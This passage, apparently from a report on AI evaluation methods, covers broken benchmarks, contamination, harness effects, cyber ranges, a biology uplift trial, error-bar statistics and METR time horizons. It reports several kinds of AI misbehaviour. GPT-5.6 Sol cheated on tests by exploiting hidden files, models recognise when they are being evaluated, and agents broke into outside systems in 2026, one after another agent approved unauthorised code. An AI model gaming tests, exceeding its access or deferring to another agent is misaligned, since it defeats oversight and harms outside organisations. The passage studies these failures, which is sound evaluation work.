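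The review had two experts read each of 46 papers, and their answers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Defining an ability well doesn't help if the test's answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for two years a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 real programming problems. For each one, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and it passes if its repaired code satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version to remove the unfair ones.

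By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were to blame, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description left open. For example, one test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

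These percentages apply only to problems that models tended to fail, so they don't mean that most of the benchmark is broken. But they explain much of the plateau. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole set. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every fair problem and no flawed one would score about 84%, only slightly more than the best models had already reached.

A model can still pass a flawed problem if it has seen the answer. Contamination occurs when test questions or their solutions end up in a model's training data, and it is hard to avoid here because the problems come from public code that many developers train on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a particular setting that the description didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning identified the setting and roughly which version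 of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, over 15 turns, to elicit details they could only have learnt in training. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original solution or parts of the description word for word for some problems. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's identification number. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because when a test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model that remembers the answer passes while one that reasons well fails.

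OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but a later audit found similar faults there. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

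Some of these faults make models look better than they are. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Models must also have passed some of the broken tasks, because the pass rate was 80.3% and fewer than 73% of the tasks are sound even on the lower estimate.

OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because its models compete on these benchmarks. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That figure is lower, but it covers only tasks that are unfairly hard, not those that are too easy to pass.

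Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A program marks each answer by comparing it with a stored solution, so if that solution is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure.

Designers can limit contamination by keeping part of a test private or writing new tasks instead of collecting public ones. They can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the test out of their training data. None of this fully protects a popular benchmark. Bean and colleagues point out that even developers acting in good faith keep the methods that raise the score, so over time they fit their models to the test.

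Even a test without errors eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The AI Security Institute's suite of self-contained cyber tasks was close to this point in May 2026. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to a limited group, solved all six every time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that models are allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates would otherwise be too high to estimate how long a task they can manage. It acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do.

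### Drawing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Evaluators can improve the prompts, add tools, train the model further on similar tasks, switch off its safeguards, or give it more time. If they don't try hard enough, the model scores low and seems less capable than it is. In a safety test this is a serious mistake, since a determined criminal may put in more effort than the evaluators did. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. To avoid this, the institute uses separate tasks for refining prompts and for scoring.

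McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how much of a model's ability a tight token budget can hide. They gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cyber tests. Evaluators usually allow far fewer tokens, typically 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 1 million for FrontierMath. When an attempt grew too long for the model's working memory, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, it was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved.

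Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work kept rising as budgets grew well beyond their usual size, although the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones when the budget was large, so testing with a small fixed budget can miss much of the progress between generations.

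Whether the model should find out during a test if its answers are right depends on the harm being tested. Someone breaking into a computer can tell when they have succeeded, so their model can keep trying until something works, but a patient asking for medical advice can't tell whether the advice is right. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at a range of budgets. Low-budget results are relevant to criminals with little money, and high-budget results to well-funded groups.

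A harness is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory during a test. It can change a score even more than the budget does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 2D puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players, who can solve all the games. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored 7.8%, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record of the game grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old messages instead of deleting them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

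That was a developer's account of its own model, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found an even larger effect with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports main scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features. The two scores came from different reasoning settings, but the adapter did far better at every setting and also cost less.

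| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

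ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers because it gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings in its products. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. An evaluator concerned about misuse needs the higher of the two scores, because nobody trying to cause harm would deliberately give a model a worse memory.

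Readers can be misled when they compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. To make a score interpretable, evaluators therefore have to report the exact model version, the harness and its tools, the number of attempts, any feedback, and the budget.

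### A simulated network in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute's cyber range The Last Ones is a demanding test of capability that imitates a company network with no active defences. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. The institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Researchers record how many steps the model completes, so an unfinished attempt is still informative. If they had recorded only complete takeovers, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero.

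According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if the developer keeps the name.

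*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's range for industrial systems. It got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary IT systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

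The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has gained access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so an attack that a real security team would have stopped still counted as a success. The test also can't show how much a criminal would gain from the model, because no one attempted the same attack without it.

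An obvious improvement is to add people who try to stop the attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that this has become necessary because simpler settings no longer challenge the models enough. But such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and the result depends partly on the defenders' skill, so a model might look harmless only because it faced an excellent team. Even the institute's later range, Zero Energy, had no human defenders.

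### A biology trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to a group with language models and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

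The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. To guard against bias, the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

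The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but among participants who attended nearly every session it was slightly larger and statistically significant.

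Other analyses also pointed to a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group completed the step. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They hadn't planned this last analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

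The models may have made a difference despite the main result. The team had chosen the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make a very large effect on typical beginners unlikely, at least with the models available at the time.

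Records of how people used the models help explain why the benefit was small. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and beginners would struggle to notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overestimate how useful models are to untrained people, but also that better-trained users might have benefited more from the models.

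The trial can't show whether a beginner could complete a whole project, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps. It also doesn't measure what AI would do for a trained biologist or an organised group. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial. The researchers consulted it on the design, but it had no authority over their decisions.

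The result also became dated quickly. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two of the eight weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. A repeat with current models would need many more participants, or a main outcome that more of them can reach. The number of steps completed would be a good choice, since it showed differences that the original outcome did not.

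## Scores, error bars and the metrics that fit a safety question

In the biology trial, the small difference between the two groups in the main result could easily have been due to chance. Chance also affects models' scores, since a different set of questions, or a second run on the same set, would probably have produced a different number. Evaluators can estimate how much scores vary for these reasons. They also have to choose which number to report, and the average pass rate, which is suitable for comparing products, is often the wrong one for a question about safety.

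### The error bar on a pass rate

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions about laboratory methods correctly, a pass rate of 80%. The evaluators want to know how it would do on all the similar questions they could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to apply standard statistics to this problem. The method treats the 200 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimates how far the sample score is likely to be from the score on the whole pool. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a pass rate p on n questions is

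SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the evaluators should report 80% ± 5.5 points. They would need four times as many questions to halve that margin.

The margin of error reflects chance in both the choice of questions and the model's answers, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Asking each question several times reduces only the variation in the answers. Miller works through a case in which the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Evaluators should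 average the repeats for each question before calculating the standard error. If they count 200 questions asked five times each as 1,000 separate results, the interval will be too narrow.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to make its answers more consistent. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can shift the score or even increase the variance. A narrow confidence interval also does not make up for a bad test. If the answer key is wrong, adding more questions of the same quality only narrows the interval around a wrong score.

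### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent of one another, which often isn't true. Suppose the 200 questions consist of 40 groups of five, with each group about one laboratory procedure. A model that knows the procedure will probably get most of the group right, so the fifth answer adds little to the first four. If the correlation between results in the same group is 0.5, the variance increases by a factor of

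1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The standard error increases by a factor of the square root of 3, from 2.8 points to 4.9, and the margin of error widens from 5.5 points to 9.6. The 200 questions contain about as much information as 67 independent ones.

Miller found that this correction can be large on real tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Since the size of the correction is hard to guess, evaluators have to calculate it from the results. They also have to do this for agent tests in which several tasks use the same software or the same kind of security flaw.

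### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model answers 148 of the 200 independent questions correctly, or 74%. If the evaluators treat the two scores as coming from separate experiments, the difference is 6 points with a margin of 8.2, so it could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, and questions that both got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the difference. Say the first model alone solved 24 questions and the second alone solved 12. Subtracting the scores question by question then gives a margin of 5.8 points, just small enough to conclude that the first model is better. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever possible, because it gives more precision without extra testing.

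Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many questions they need. To detect a real difference of 3 points four times out of five, they need about 970 independent questions, under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 13 points. With ten answers to each question, it is 7.5 points.

Many safety tests are far smaller. On the UK cyber range The Last Ones, one version of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and a later version finished 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance even if the two were equally capable. With so few attempts, the number of steps completed is more informative than the number of attempts finished. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported no uncertainty, so reporting any would be an improvement.

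### What a clean record leaves open

The formula for the standard error is unreliable when a model always passes or always fails. If a safeguard blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test, the failure rate and the calculated standard error are both zero, which would mean the safeguard certainly never fails.

A better calculation uses the chance of getting a clean record by luck, which is (1 − f)ⁿ for a safeguard that fails at a rate f in n independent trials. A safeguard that lets through 1% of requests would have a perfect record over 300 trials about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 trials with no failures, the evaluators can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. For n trials with no failures, the highest rate they can't rule out is approximately 3/n.

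| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A 1% failure rate may be fine for a shopping assistant, but for a chatbot that receives a million harmful requests a year, it means 10,000 harmful answers. Perfect scores on capability tests also leave uncertainty about the true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy range, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

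The bound also requires independent trials. If the 300 requests are really 60 requests in five wordings each, and the safeguard treats all five wordings alike, the evaluators have only 60 trials and can't rule out a failure rate of 4%. More importantly, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test, while attackers look for requests the evaluators didn't think of, so even 30,000 clean trials can't replace a skilled red team.

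### One success in ten tries, or ten out of ten

An average success rate also doesn't account for repeated attempts. Suppose a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working each time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Reporting only that the safeguard blocks 90% of attempts would make it sound much safer than it is.

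Reliability, by contrast, requires every attempt to succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a monthly payroll without a mistake, its chance of getting ten months in a row right is again 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. Pass@k suits questions about misuse, where one success may be enough to do harm, while pass^k suits work in which a single failure is serious.

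Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which often isn't true. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

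Safeguards could behave the same way. A 10% average success rate for attacks could mean that every harmful request has a 10% chance of working, or that one request in ten always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a randomly chosen request ten times leaves the attacker's chance at 10%. An evaluator who tries each request only once can't tell these cases apart.

A real attacker, however, would learn from each refusal and change the request, so the chance of success could rise with every attempt. The developer can respond by blocking accounts. If each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of being detected and getting the attacker blocked, the chance of success within ten tries falls from 65% to about 34%, assuming the attacker can't open a new account. A realistic safeguard metric therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what happens after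 a failed one.

### How METR turns success rates into hours

A pass rate means little unless you know how hard the tasks are, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show progress over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR addressed this by combining three sets of tasks that differ widely in difficulty. The shortest tasks take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest can take an expert eight hours. METR puts them on one scale by measuring each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

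*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a few very slow people than an ordinary average does. Models attempted each task about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and six times in METR's more recent tests.

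METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted chance of success, P, is one half. P equals 0.8 when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

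On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is almost 11 times the second, which corresponds to a β of about 0.58. The same curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. A manager who sees only "nearly five hours" in a headline could hand over half a day's work without checking it, when the model would fail about half the time.

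Safety decisions may depend on much higher or lower success rates. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds and a 10% horizon of about 200 hours, but neither figure is credible. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. The 10% figure is far longer than most of the tasks behind the original estimates, which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). An attacker who can retry many times would care most about the 10% horizon, which the task suite can't measure for a model this capable.

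The time horizon measures task difficulty, but people also often mistake it for how long an AI model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### The limits of the tasks and the human times

METR's tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people who attempt them start with little background knowledge, so a two-hour task would take a new contractor two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

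Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these problems make the metric almost useless for judging whether AI will replace human workers. He points out that few of the tasks penalize mistakes and none involves working with or against others, and he considers METR's sample of people too small and unrepresentative. These are good reasons not to use the time horizon to forecast employment. They matter less for judging whether a model can carry out long technical tasks that a program can check, as in some cyberattacks.

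*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the human completion times affect the results. METR's averages leave out people who tried and failed, so a difficult task can look shorter than it is. Including these failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which the 2025 paper put at about seven months since 2019, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend therefore seems more reliable than any single horizon. It could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis couldn't test.

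The assumed relationship between human time and task difficulty is another source of error. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for the models hardly rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This particularly affects 80% horizons, which often fall in the range where a small improvement in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot.

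### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a horizon, evaluators need tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that models couldn't do. In January, it moved to a larger suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so changing the tasks did not overturn the earlier results.

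A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to exhausting the new suite as well. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess the human time for many of them. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

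An interval this wide makes safety decisions difficult. If a developer had promised stronger security for models with a 24-hour horizon, Opus 4.6's central estimate would have been below the threshold, but its true horizon could well have been above it. The developer would need to decide in advance whether to act on the central estimate or the upper end of the interval, and a cautious policy would use the upper end.

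### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, the choice of scoring rule made an even bigger difference than the shortage of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

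| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating in the same attempts as success would put Sol far ahead of both.

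METR has a good reason for its standard rule of counting cheating attempts as failures, because the human times come from people who solved the tasks properly. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do ten hours of programming. But it might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

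The right rule also depends on the threat model. An evaluator concerned about cyberattacks would want to know whether a model can find and exploit flaws in its surroundings, even though this is weak evidence of its programming ability. Cheating is also evidence of propensity, so its frequency deserves a separate score. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so that score needs careful interpretation. Detecting cheating also involves judgement. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before settling the score.

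METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based that judgement on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable when a test fails, but it made an outside evaluation of a serious risk depend partly on the developer's own scores.

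### Longer tasks and work without an answer key

METR published its next round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

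The results for Opus 4.6 were so imprecise because there were too few long tasks, and adding longer tasks addresses that shortage. Open-ended tasks require someone to decide what counts as good work, a problem that METR's original suite avoided. If METR's staff disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, their disagreement becomes part of the error, and no formula based only on the number of tasks will include it.

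Developers have begun to publish success rates from their own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

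The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts such figures into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and compares them with benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The size of this gap is uncertain, because he derives the benchmark horizons from general capability scores instead of direct tests, and adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The two sets of horizons also use different measures of human time. METR's times come from people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would be three to four times as long.

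## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Naam's estimated gap between benchmark results and real research work is a sign of weak external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. A result describes one model doing certain tasks under certain conditions. Anyone who uses it to predict the model's behaviour after release assumes that the differences between the test and real use don't matter much.

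*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes models for detecting pneumonia that performed better at some hospitals than at others, and there was evidence that they could exploit information specific to a hospital. Testers can check such a model on scans from more hospitals, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder to test because nobody knows what its users will type. A user's next message depends partly on the chatbot's replies, the interface and the user's task. Anyone predicting the chatbot's failure rate must therefore assume that future conversations will resemble those in the test.

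### What differs between a test and real use

Evaluators write many of their prompts themselves, or collect prompts that have caused problems before, so failure rates in tests can differ widely from those in ordinary use.

Tools and instructions can make an even bigger difference. After its models broke into outside systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test to measure how readily a model would do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A result obtained without them would greatly overstate the risk from ChatGPT, but it is still the relevant result for OpenAI's own laboratories, where the model was running without them.

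Agents can also work for much longer than many tests last. According to Anthropic, the test runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic is now extending its tests of behaviour to thousands of steps. Other agents can also influence a model. In the OpenAI incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's system, but went ahead after a second agent approved it.

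Developers also keep adjusting a product after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

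Evaluators acknowledge these limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a model to a complete system to several agents adds more sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research non-profit, said there was no single answer to whether current evaluations are sufficient, but counted them among the best evidence available. Mallen thought evaluations had provided fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

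### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and may act differently when they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It identified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, and wrongly identified only 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

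This shows what the model can recognise when asked, but not whether it was thinking about it during the tests or changed its behaviour. It still limits what a clean result can prove. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test but could have recognised 98.9% of them as tests, only 11 runs show what it does when it can't tell that it is being tested. In the worst case, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour completely, so evaluators can rely only on those 11 clean runs and can't rule out a failure rate as high as 24%. If recognition has no effect, all 1,000 runs count, and evaluators can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. They can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

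One partial check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this comparison to judge whether safety tests of the Beam model are realistic enough to trust. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests. This similarity is only modestly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

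Models can make the opposite mistake as well. In several incidents in 2026, models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

### Tests that reached real systems

To measure a dangerous capability, evaluators may take an unreleased model, switch off its protections, give it something to attack and run it many times. If the barrier around the test fails, there may be nothing else to stop the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describe faults in how the testers set up and monitored their environments. OpenAI, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents.

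| Tester or developer | When | Scale | Faults in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warning signs from May; Hugging Face break-in on 11–13 July | About 1,200 agents | Production safeguards and monitoring left off; tasks that may have had no solution; missed warnings |
| Anthropic | One incident in January, three from April onwards | Seven runs | Internet connection left open by mistake; no stated limits on targets; too little monitoring |
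| Google | May | Three companies' systems | Internet connection left open by mistake |
| Meta | Disclosed by August | At least one outside organisation | Same fault as in the Google case |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | Internet deliberately open; no monitoring designed to watch the test live; some tasks set up wrongly |

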